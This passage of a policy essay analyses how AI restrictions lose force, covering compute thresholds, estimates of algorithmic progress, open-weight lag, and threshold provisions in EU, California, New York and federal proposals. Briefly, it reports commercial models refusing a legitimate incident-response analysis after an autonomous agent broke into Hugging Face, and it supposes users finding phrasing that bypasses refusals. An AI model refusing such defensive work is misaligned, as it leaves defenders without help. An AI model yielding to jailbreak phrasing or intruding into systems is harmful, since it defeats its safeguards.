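# Keeping AI restrictions effective: indexed thresholds, capability triggers, tamper resistance, chip controls and structured access

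## How restrictions on AI lose force, and how to measure a delay

Governments and AI developers restrict advanced AI models. A law can impose duties on anyone who trains a model above a certain size, a company can decline to publish a model that helps with hacking, and engineers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Many such restrictions weaken over the years even though nobody has changed their wording or design, a loss of effect called safeguard decay. Most of the measures proposed against it slow it but don't stop it, so it is useful to ask how many months or years each one delays the loss.

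### How developers build a model, and who holds it

An AI model consists mainly of numbers called weights, which determine its output for a given input. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, using examples. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, about 53,000 of these chips would need a week to perform 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a first filter. Developers can estimate compute before training starts and outsiders can verify it, but it is a crude proxy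 for danger, so capability tests should follow for models above the threshold.

The first stage of training is pretraining, in which tens or hundreds of thousands of chips run for weeks or months while the model learns patterns from enormous quantities of text, images and other data (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly the resulting model predicts text it has not seen. Developers then refine the model through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed, such as a program that runs or a correct answer in mathematics. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much. That advice fits less well now, because Bengio and colleagues report that since January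 2025 improvements have come increasingly from these later stages and from letting a model compute for longer while it answers.

Scaffolding is software that developers build around a finished model. It gives the model tools such as a web browser, lets it plan, and runs it in a loop until a task is done. A model in a good scaffold works as an agent and can do things it cannot do in a plain chat window, even though its weights are the same. Elicitation is the effort to draw out everything a model can do through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training.

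Who has the weights also matters. The developer of a closed model keeps them and lets people send requests to its servers, while anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall weights once they are published, and that users can remove the safeguards much more easily than on a closed model.

### Three routes of decay

The best-understood way restrictions lose force is that training gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They express performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where f_h gives the number of operations that an investment of i dollars buys at current chip prices, and f_a gives the performance those operations yield with current training methods.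 Both functions rise over time. The rise in f_a, called algorithmic progress, lowers the training compute needed for a given capability. Effective compute accounts for this progress by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gained since a reference date, so 10^25 FLOP used with methods four times as efficient as those at the reference date counts as 4 × 10^25.

Under the formula, the investment needed for a given level of performance falls over time, so more actors can reach a given capability (the access effect). The performance achievable with a given investment also rises, so the leading actors reach higher capabilities (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues illustrate both effects with a "Capability X" that no one can train a model to have at first. Then a large investor can, later a company with a moderate budget, and finally an individual. By that time the large investor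 has moved well past X. This simple version assumes constant spending and equal access to new methods. In practice, the leaders have raised their spending faster than others and kept their methods secret, which widens their lead. A ceiling on useful performance would let the others catch up.

The two effects create different problems for a regulator. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, separates "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". A government can keep track of the most advanced developers by continuing to watch a few large companies, but to keep a particular capability away from terrorists it has to control more people every year. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, think such rules could someday extend to individual citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable. If a compute threshold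 is fixed in FLOP, better methods bring dangerous capabilities below it, while cheaper chips bring more small developers above it. Heim and Koessler therefore find reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it.

Weights can also leave the developer's control through theft, a leak or deliberate publication. Meta's Llama leaked online in 2023, a week after the company began sharing it with researchers on request, according to Bernardi and colleagues. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Publication is the usual route, and it can be quick. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot made its Kimi K3 model available on its own servers on July 16, 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. However, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run the model, so a person who can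 download it may still be unable to use it. Even when a model's weights stay private, a rival can reproduce some of its capability by training another model on its outputs, a technique known as distillation.

Better tools are the remaining way restrictions lose force, and the hardest to foresee. Heim and Koessler cite estimates from 2023 that improvements made after pretraining could help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. SANS, a cybersecurity training organization, describes researchers who in 2026 put a mid-tier open-weight model into a purpose-built system of cooperating agents and found previously unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser, without training a stronger model. A new scaffold like this can raise the abilities of every copy already in circulation, so a developer's finding in March that a model is harmless may no longer hold in September.

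### Five measures against decay

An indexed threshold is a compute threshold that changes under a rule or a scheduled review. It addresses cheaper training but not weights already in circulation, and it accounts for better tools only if the reviewers look for them.

A capability trigger is a test result that brings a restriction or safeguard into force, regardless of how much compute went into the model. It addresses cheaper training more directly than any count of FLOP does, and it also addresses better tools, provided that testers repeat the test with current tools.

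Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to a model's weights or internal workings. Developers try to achieve it with special training methods or by removing dangerous material from the training data. It matters when weights leave the developer's control, because a published model has only the protections its developer built into it.

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions in or on an AI chip that report or limit where or how someone uses it. They address cheaper training as long as training a dangerous model still takes many chips, and escaped weights as long as running the model does. Toner doubts that they would stop terrorists, who will eventually need very few chips, but thinks they might help states verify an agreement with each other.

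Structured access lets people use a model through a service the developer controls, without giving them the weights. Its main purpose is to keep the weights from leaking. It also provides some defense against better tools, because the developer can see new patterns of use, change the safeguards and close accounts.

### What counts as time bought

Time bought is the delay a measure adds between a capability's first appearance and its availability without the restriction. It can be shorter than the whole interval, because some of the delay might have occurred without the measure. In a hypothetical case, a developer finds on January 15 that its new model can break into the control systems of water plants. It keeps the weights private and offers the model only through its own service, which refuses such requests. On July 15 another company publishes the weights of an equally capable model, and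 anyone can download it and remove the refusals.

The gap is six months. If the developer would otherwise have published the weights on the first day, the restriction delayed access by the full six months. If the developer had always meant to hold the weights back until April 15 for commercial reasons, the restriction added three months. If users discovered a phrasing in the middle of March that reliably got past the refusals, the capability was available without the restriction from then on, and the delay was two months whatever happened in July. If the July model had a tamper-resistant safeguard that took attackers three weeks to remove, that safeguard added three weeks.

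The easiest measure for outsiders to observe is the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and an open-weight model matching it. Commey cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute of four to seven months, based on cybersecurity tests. The lag equals the delay gained by restricting a model only if the developer would otherwise have published it immediately and its safeguards held throughout. The delay also varies by actor. A foreign intelligence service may have had a comparable model of its own in February, while a lone criminal without 64 chips may still lack one in December.

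Studies often report a higher cost or a better chance of detection as if it were a delay. Bernardi and colleagues separate the three by tracing harm through a chain of events: someone develops a capability, it diffuses to users, a user does something dangerous with it, and this causes an initial harm and then wider damage. Withholding weights delays diffusion. A safeguard that takes 10,000 training steps to remove, where an older one took ten, raises the cost of misuse, but an attacker with enough money can still remove it the same afternoon. A service that notices an attack and closes the account has detected misuse that had already begun.

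If the price of obtaining a capability halves every h months, a measure that multiplies that price by k delays an actor with a fixed budget by up to h × log2(k) months. With a halving time of six months, an eightfold increase would delay someone who could only just have afforded the original price by eighteen months, but it would not delay someone who could already pay eight times as much. An experiment that reports only k is therefore not enough to calculate the delay, which also depends on the attacker's budget and how fast the price falls.

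### Why a temporary delay can be worth having

Toner argues that a restriction can be useful even if everyone expects it to fail. She calls the gap between the most advanced models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. In the invented case, the operators of water plants could use the months before July to repair their control systems, and the repairs would still protect them afterwards. Toner's suggestions, some of which need no AI, include helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, building defensive software with the best models before equally capable ones become widely available, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment.

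Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay its end by withholding open releases, and researchers can start it sooner by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. If tests in October had shown that the water-plant capability was close, defenders would have had nine months, with no change in either release date. She concedes that the buffer may be too short, or that a new technique may suddenly make models already in circulation far better at hacking. Pilz and colleagues, who had earlier written of a "critical period" before a capability spreads, add that some fields, perhaps biotechnology, may favor the attacker so heavily that preparation cannot keep up.

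Commey objects that withholding a model delays only the people who have no substitute for it. A state agency or an organized criminal group may steal weights, distill a closed model or turn to a foreign one. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains open-source software often can't do any of these, so the restriction may delay defenders longer than the attackers it targets. Something like this happened in July 2026, after an autonomous agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its response team asked commercial models to analyze the attack, but they refused because the material contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

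Even when selected defenders get the model early, the head start counts only if they have protection running before attackers find a substitute and before public release. Commey gives the probability of that as

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ the rate at which capable attackers obtain a substitute, and τ the length of the window in years. With Commey's illustrative baseline, in which defenders need about five months on average and attackers a little over a year, a six-month window succeeds about 60% of the time. Let the defenders need two years on average, and it succeeds about 18% of the time. None of this makes immediate release the better policy. Publication also arms opportunists who would never have found a substitute, and in Commey's simulations controlled access comes out best where such misuse is severe and sophisticated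 attackers are slow to find alternatives.

So the value of a buffer depends largely on how fast defenders work, and the early signs are not encouraging. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and withheld it from general release while sharing it with defenders. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, suggested that if other developers did the same, a six-month lag could provide time to prepare, though it saw a problem with who counts as a defender. According to Aspen Digital's *beyond model restrictions*, Mythos and other new models have since made it possible to find more software flaws faster, but repairs have not sped up to match.

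## Statistical estimates: how fast a fixed compute threshold falls behind

A compute threshold set by a legislature stays fixed until someone changes it, while the training compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. How fast it falls determines how long the threshold covers the models its drafters intended. Developers can measure this rate with their own experiments, but outsiders have to infer it from published models. Outsiders' estimates range from less than a 2-fold reduction per year to more than 100-fold.

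Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g every year. A capability that takes C operations today will then take C/g^t after t years, and a fixed threshold will fall behind by a factor of ten every 1/log10(g) years. Researchers often give the time it takes for the needed compute to halve instead, which is 12/log2(g) months.

| Yearly factor g | Halving time | Time to lose an order of magnitude | Compute needed in three years for what takes 10^25 FLOP today |
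|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 3.3 years | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 1 year | 10^22 |
| 50 | 2.1 months | 0.6 years | 8 × 10^19 |

The formula also shows how long a safety margin lasts. If a regulator expects a dangerous capability to need 10^26 FLOP and cautiously sets the threshold at 10^25, developers can reach the capability without crossing the threshold after 3.3 years at g = 2, but after seven months at g = 50. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that took 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train in 2022 and, at g = 3, would take only about 1,000 in 2024. Chips also deliver about 1.3 times more operations per dollar each year. This doesn't affect a threshold counted in FLOP, but at g = 3 it means the cost of training a model with a given capability falls 3.9 times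 a year, or tenfold in about 20 months.

The bottom row of the table is hard to believe. After three years at g = 50, a single A100 chip could train a model that now takes 10^25 FLOP in three days. A rate measured over a few months evidently can't hold for years at every scale.

### From public data to a yearly rate

The simplest method is to pick a score on some test, list the models that reached it, and keep each one that used less training compute than any before it. A line through those points, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives g. This method assumes very little, but each line may rest on a handful of models, and one unusual pair can badly distort the estimate. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. If compute kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of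 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns of this problem and calls the method quite unreliable. Its estimates from the method ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold reductions a year, with a median around 10-fold.

The alternative is to write down an equation that relates compute, date and performance, and to fit it to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a known scaling law:

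L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. The other letters are constants. They then treated a model from a later year as if it had more weights and more training text than it really has, and estimated from the data how fast these two "effective" quantities grow. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates together give the growth of effective compute.

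The researchers collected more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023, of which about 231 had enough information to use, with results on Wikipedia text and the Penn Treebank, another long-standing benchmark. After trying around 90 versions of the equation, they chose one in which the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, a fixed threshold falls behind by a factor of ten in 2.3 years, with a range of 15 months to four years. "Halves every eight months" became the standard figure and is the source of the 3-times-a-year rate in the H100 example. It is now mostly of historical interest, because the data stop in 2023 and cover only pretraining.

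A more recent estimate uses test scores instead of loss. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) fitted a regression to the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. The regression splits each score into the contributions of training compute, release period and developer, plus a remainder specific to the model. The release-period contribution measures progress shared by all developers. By this measure, reaching a late-2024 score in early 2023 would have taken 7.5 times more compute, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of roughly 3 or 4 a year.

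But Mertens and colleagues also tracked the smallest model to reach a low fixed score, 15% after a correction for guessing. The compute needed to reach it fell 50-fold among ten major developers, and close to 8,000-fold when they included small ones. Over about two years, that is 7-fold and 90-fold a year. The same data therefore support a g of 3, 7 or 90, depending on whether g describes the average model or the one that needs the least compute, and on which developers are included. The model that needs the least compute matters more for a threshold, because it is the most likely to fall below it. Estimates based on that model are also more prone to error, because underestimating a model's compute makes it look like a record.

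Early versions of the analysis in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025) gave rates such as 200 times a year because a couple of models had wrong compute figures in the database. Developers often don't disclose training compute, so the models with usable figures are a skewed sample. OpenAI's o1, for instance, probably reached Grok 3's level of performance earlier, and plausibly with less compute, but it is left out because it has no good public compute estimate. The pretraining losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 provide some of the missing information for that one company.

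Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 paper, reviewed the evidence in 2026 for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. At the central estimate, a fixed threshold would fall behind by a factor of 10 in one year. Across the range, that would take between seven months and 3.3 years. Ho says the estimate might be different on another day. The 2024 equation also rests on the assumption that all laboratories are equally efficient at any given date, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower.

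The guess is above 3 mainly because of later training. None of the estimates fully captures it, because developers publish very little about how much compute it takes. But according to work cited in Ho's review, early reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as roughly ten times the training compute would have achieved. As a cruder check, the review compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. The newer model used about the same training compute but does much better on a general knowledge exam, which implies an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year. When choosing a value for a model of AI research, Tadepalli (2026) noted in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the estimates still differed by an order of magnitude in October 2026.

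### The price of running a model

One figure of 3 times a year, from *The Price of Progress* by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), measures a different quantity, the cost of running a model at a given level of performance. They took price lists for April 2024 to November 2025 from the Internet Archive and multiplied each price by the amount of text a model reads and writes in a test. This gave them 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but only 21 prices on a test of software repair. They then regressed the logarithm of the price on score and date.

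Among models that no earlier one had beaten on both price and score, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Part of that decline came from competition reducing profits, and part from cheaper hardware. To remove the effect of competition, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so their prices should stay near cost. To remove the effect of hardware, they divided by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was a factor of 3.2 a year on the science questions and 3.3 on competition mathematics, with 90% intervals of about 1.5 to 7 and 1.4 to 8. These estimates depend heavily on which models are included. With every open-weight model in the sample, the price on the science questions fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year. Hardware prices fell faster, so the remaining factor drops to 0.85, which would mean that methods became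 slightly less efficient.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a skeptical essay from February 2026, compares this result with the eight-month halving time and a guess of 4 times a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It argues that the three figures describe different things and agree only by coincidence. That seems right, at least for the price study. How fast a threshold in training FLOP falls behind depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. The rate at which running costs fall matters for weights that have already escaped, because it affects how soon someone with few chips can use a model of that ability. If the 64-chip minimum for Kimi K3 fell as fast as running costs, by a factor of 3 a year, an equally able model two years later would need about seven chips.

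### How much of it is data

Estimates of algorithmic progress count anything that lets a model do more with the same compute, including better training data as well as better training methods. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data accounts for most of it. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter and rewrite the text heavily, generate much of it with other models, and pay experts to write material for the tasks they care about.

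Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by separating improvements in models from improvements in data. They compared the design of GPT-2, released in 2019, with that of the newer OLMo-2. They also compared a 2019 collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, containing about 9 billion tokens (word fragments), with far larger and better filtered collections from 2025. Most of the improvement came with the data, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models hardly mattered. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by the price study's lead author, similarly finds that progress is only about 1.6 times a year when data and model size are held fixed.

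The skeptical essay gives a similar breakdown for GPT-2, which OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later, a hobbyist-scale project called nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. The essay attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to better data, 5 to better learning methods, and 2.5 to more efficient use of the machines. Without the hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or just under 2 times a year. The individual factors are guesses, but the total shows that the cost of training can fall very far even when g is low.

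Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, complicates the count further. DistilBERT, an early example cited in Ho's review, kept 97% of the larger model's ability while using 3% of the training compute. Researchers normally leave out the larger model's compute, so each distilled model appears to be a large efficiency gain. For a regulator that gain is largely real, because the small model falls below the threshold, although a developer must first cross the threshold to train the large model. How quickly distillation makes a threshold less effective therefore depends partly on who can access the large model's outputs.

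### Gains that appear only at scale

Ho and colleagues had already noted in 2024 that their halving time implied methods had improved about 22,000-fold since 2014, yet they saw no saving anywhere near that size in their data. They suspected that some improvements help large models much more than small ones.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first ran ablations. They replaced individual components of a small modern model with their older versions and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but when the researchers made all the changes at once they measured a factor of only 7.9, which left most of the historical gain unexplained.

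They next trained LSTMs, a standard design for language models before 2017, and Transformers, which replaced them, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute. It needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, and the trend implies 77 times less at budgets typical of 2017. Extrapolated to 2023 budgets of about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. A 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data contributes a further factor of 3.7, again mostly at large scale, and everything else they included contributes 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains reduce the compute needed about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1 times a year.

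Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain over the whole period was perhaps 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP, a tiny budget by current standards. At that rate, 1.3 times a year, a threshold set at that scale would take more than eight years to fall behind by a factor of ten.

Some measured progress therefore needs no new ideas. A mixture-of-experts model is a Transformer that uses only part of its weights for each piece of text. If developers keep its design unchanged but train it with more compute each year, its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. Its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a constant factor of 2, so the same series of models shows rapid progress or none depending on the comparison. An estimate of g therefore needs a stated starting point, and an estimate that starts from methods nobody uses any more is a poor guide to the next two years.

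The largest models in the experiments had 29 million weights, and Ho complains that the result depends on "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude of compute. The experiments also leave out data, reinforcement learning and everything after 2023. How much scale inflates an estimate also depends on the period the estimate covers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a company trains with 10^25 FLOP one year and 3 × 10^25 the next. Last year's methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, which is about a threefold gain. If the company used the new methods with last year's compute, it would find a 2.5-fold gain. The correction may therefore be small over a single year, even if it is very large over a decade.

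If the important methods help mainly in large training runs, a developer with a small budget gains much less from them, and Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress for small developers has been closer to the pace of hardware. Forethought, a research organization, used an earlier version of their results, which had higher totals, in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. It calculated that efficiency doubled about every 7 months while compute grew, but would have taken about 13 months to double at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Forethought infers that a hard cap on the size of training runs would stay effective longer than people had assumed.

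A compute threshold, however, is weaker than a cap because it attaches duties to large runs without stopping them. Leading developers therefore keep learning what works at scale and releasing models that others can learn from. Small developers may gain little from a better architecture but a lot from learning from a stronger model. This would help explain why Mertens and colleagues found such large compute savings among small models, while training compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

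### Catching up with the leaders

Scher distinguishes two rates that the literature often conflates. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls after somebody first reaches it. Frontier progress is how quickly better methods improve the best models, for a given growth in compute. Frontier progress is hard to observe because it depends on what would have happened if, for example, a laboratory in 2012 had trained a vastly larger model with the methods of the time. Catch-up progress makes a fixed compute threshold less effective. Followers can train on the leader's outputs, and they know from the start that the the capability is attainable. Both are reasons to expect catch-up progress to be faster than frontier progress.

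Scher estimated catch-up, the rate at which the training compute needed for a given capability falls. For each of a dozen levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, Scher drew a trend line using models from 2023 to 2025. The median line gives a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average gives almost 60-fold. As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. The newer one, released seven and a half months later, outperformed the older one with about a tenth of the training compute, which is roughly a 40-fold fall per year. After weighing these results against other studies, Scher settled on 20-fold per year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

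In the comments, one critic pointed out that individual lines across the different versions of the analysis ranged from about 1.2 times a year to more than 19,000, which cast doubt on the method. The critic also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result, but withdrew that point after Scher removed both and the average fell only to 44 while the median stayed at 16. Other objections stand. Later models have had more training aimed at the tests, and some may have seen the questions. Reasoning models also need less compute in training because they use more when they answer.

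Scher and the critic disagreed less than it first seemed. Scher forecast that the compute needed to reach one particular test score would fall 20-fold between September 2025 and September 2026, and the critic forecast about 13-fold. Both thought 3-fold a year was too low an estimate for catch-up. They differed more over how much of such a fall reflects real ability. This matters for a threshold aimed at dangerous capabilities, because a model that has only been trained to score well on a test is no better at the dangerous tasks that concern the regulator.

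A rough calculation shows how soon a developer with less compute could match the leader's current model at these rates. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Suppose a follower always trains with a tenth of the leader's compute and both budgets grow 5 times a year, which is the rate Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives for frontier language models as of November 2026. If g is the factor by which training efficiency improves each year, the follower matches the leader's current model after 1/log10(5g) years. That is ten months at g = 3, seven at g = 10 and five at g = 50. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in cybersecurity, which fits a g of 10 or more better than the old figure of 3. At g = 10, the follower's matching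 model takes only about a quarter of the original's compute, so a threshold set just below the leader's training run would not cover it.

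## Laws and forecasts: thresholds that are revised or indexed

To keep a rule covering the same capabilities as training them takes less compute, a legislature has to lower its compute threshold or let someone else do so. The European Union, California and New York have laws that set a compute threshold and include a way to reconsider it. So far nobody seems to have used these provisions to change a threshold, and the American provisions favor raising thresholds over lowering them.

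### Who can change the number

The European Commission has the most freedom to revise its threshold. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has extra duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting, though it can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. It would do so by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) points out that the threshold can be raised or lowered.

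The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute than the threshold, based on criteria such as its benchmark results, its training data and how many businesses use it. An efficient model can therefore come under the rules without a change to the threshold. Neither American law has an equivalent provision.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers that also had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The state's Department of Technology must review these definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes to the Legislature, according to the text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

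California has twice considered stronger measures than yearly recommendations. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition by regulation every year, according to the California Legislature's summary. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers it covered. Amendments meant to satisfy opponents replaced that power with the yearly recommendations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis.

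Recommendations take time to become law. The California Department of Technology stopped accepting public input on June 1, 2026. If legislators pass a new definition in 2027, it would ordinarily take effect on January 1, 2028, nineteen months after the input period closed. Over that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 6 if it falls by a factor of 3 each year, or about 38 if it falls by a factor of 10.

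The department's instructions also point toward a higher threshold. It must keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), interprets the review as a way to prevent scope creep as more models cross 10^26. But the Legislature stated in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require additional legislation.

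New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, sets the same 10^26-operation threshold and $500 million cutoff as California's law. Starting in 2028, a new state office must report every year and may recommend updates. The office can also write rules to implement the act, but the rulemaking clause does not mention the threshold.

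The original version of the RAISE Act would have been harder to escape. It combined 10^26 operations with compute costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Mondaq, a legal news service, describes another clause covering smaller models with similar capabilities whose compute cost more than $5 million. That clause addressed distillation, one of the main ways a model below a threshold can gain the capabilities of one above it. The amended text has no equivalent.

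California's first review was still outstanding in August 2026, when the state's page for *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listed no filed report. In November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, still treated which companies SB 53 should cover as a question for California to settle.

### Two federal proposals

In July 2026 members of Congress from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would base developers' duties on their size (Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, according to a summary from Lori Trahan's office (2026). Raising the thresholds could exempt companies from a rule that has grown too broad, but it couldn't restore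 coverage of a capability that can now be developed without reaching them.

In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) recommended federal duties for developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. A developer would also need more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue, adjusted for inflation, or more than $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research and development. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that dangerous models may take less compute to train in future, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

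A draft bill based on this framework leaked in October. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said it put the framework's ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices, according to a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The venture capitalist David Sacks objected that a compute threshold of 10^25 would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). That is plausible for the compute test alone. But if the draft kept the framework's revenue and spending tests, it would not cover most startups, whatever they trained.

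AI safety advocates complained instead that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The 10^25 figure remains a company's recommendation for a new federal law, not a formal proposal to amend SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

### A falling line and a rising line

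"Updating the threshold" can mean two opposite things. If the aim is to keep covering a particular capability, the line has to fall as fast as the compute needed for that capability, by a factor of g every year. If the aim is to cover whichever models are the most advanced at the time, the line has to rise with the largest training run, which has been growing about 5 times a year. Starting both at California's 10^26 FLOP gives these positions:

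| | Now | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds capability constant, g = 3 | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Holds capability constant, g = 10 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 |
| Fixed | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Follows the largest training run | 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.25 × 10^28 |

After two years, the rising line is about 225 times as high as the falling one at g = 3, and 2,500 times as high at g = 10. A reviewer told only to keep the definition up to date could defend either line.

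The number 10^26 is also older than the laws that use it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold at that level. If that threshold had fallen by a factor of 3 each year, it would now be about 3 × 10^24. If it had fallen by a factor of 2.4 each year, it would have been close to Anthropic's recommended 10^25 in June 2026. The recommendation is therefore modest if the purpose is to cover what the 2023 threshold covered.

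The choice of threshold determines how long a rule covers a capability. Suppose the largest model acquires a dangerous capability this month, and the threshold is a tenth of that model's training compute. If the threshold is fixed, a developer can train an equally capable model below it after 25 months at g = 3, 12 months at g = 10 or seven months at g = 50. If the threshold stays at a tenth of the largest run, it rises while the compute needed for the capability falls, and the periods shrink to ten, seven and five months. By then the largest models have had the capability for months, but it is no less dangerous. A threshold that falls as fast as the compute needed covers the capability indefinitely.

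These periods measure how long the rule applies, which does not in itself gain time. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its safety practices and report incidents, but it doesn't stop anyone from releasing a model.

### Choosing who or what moves the line

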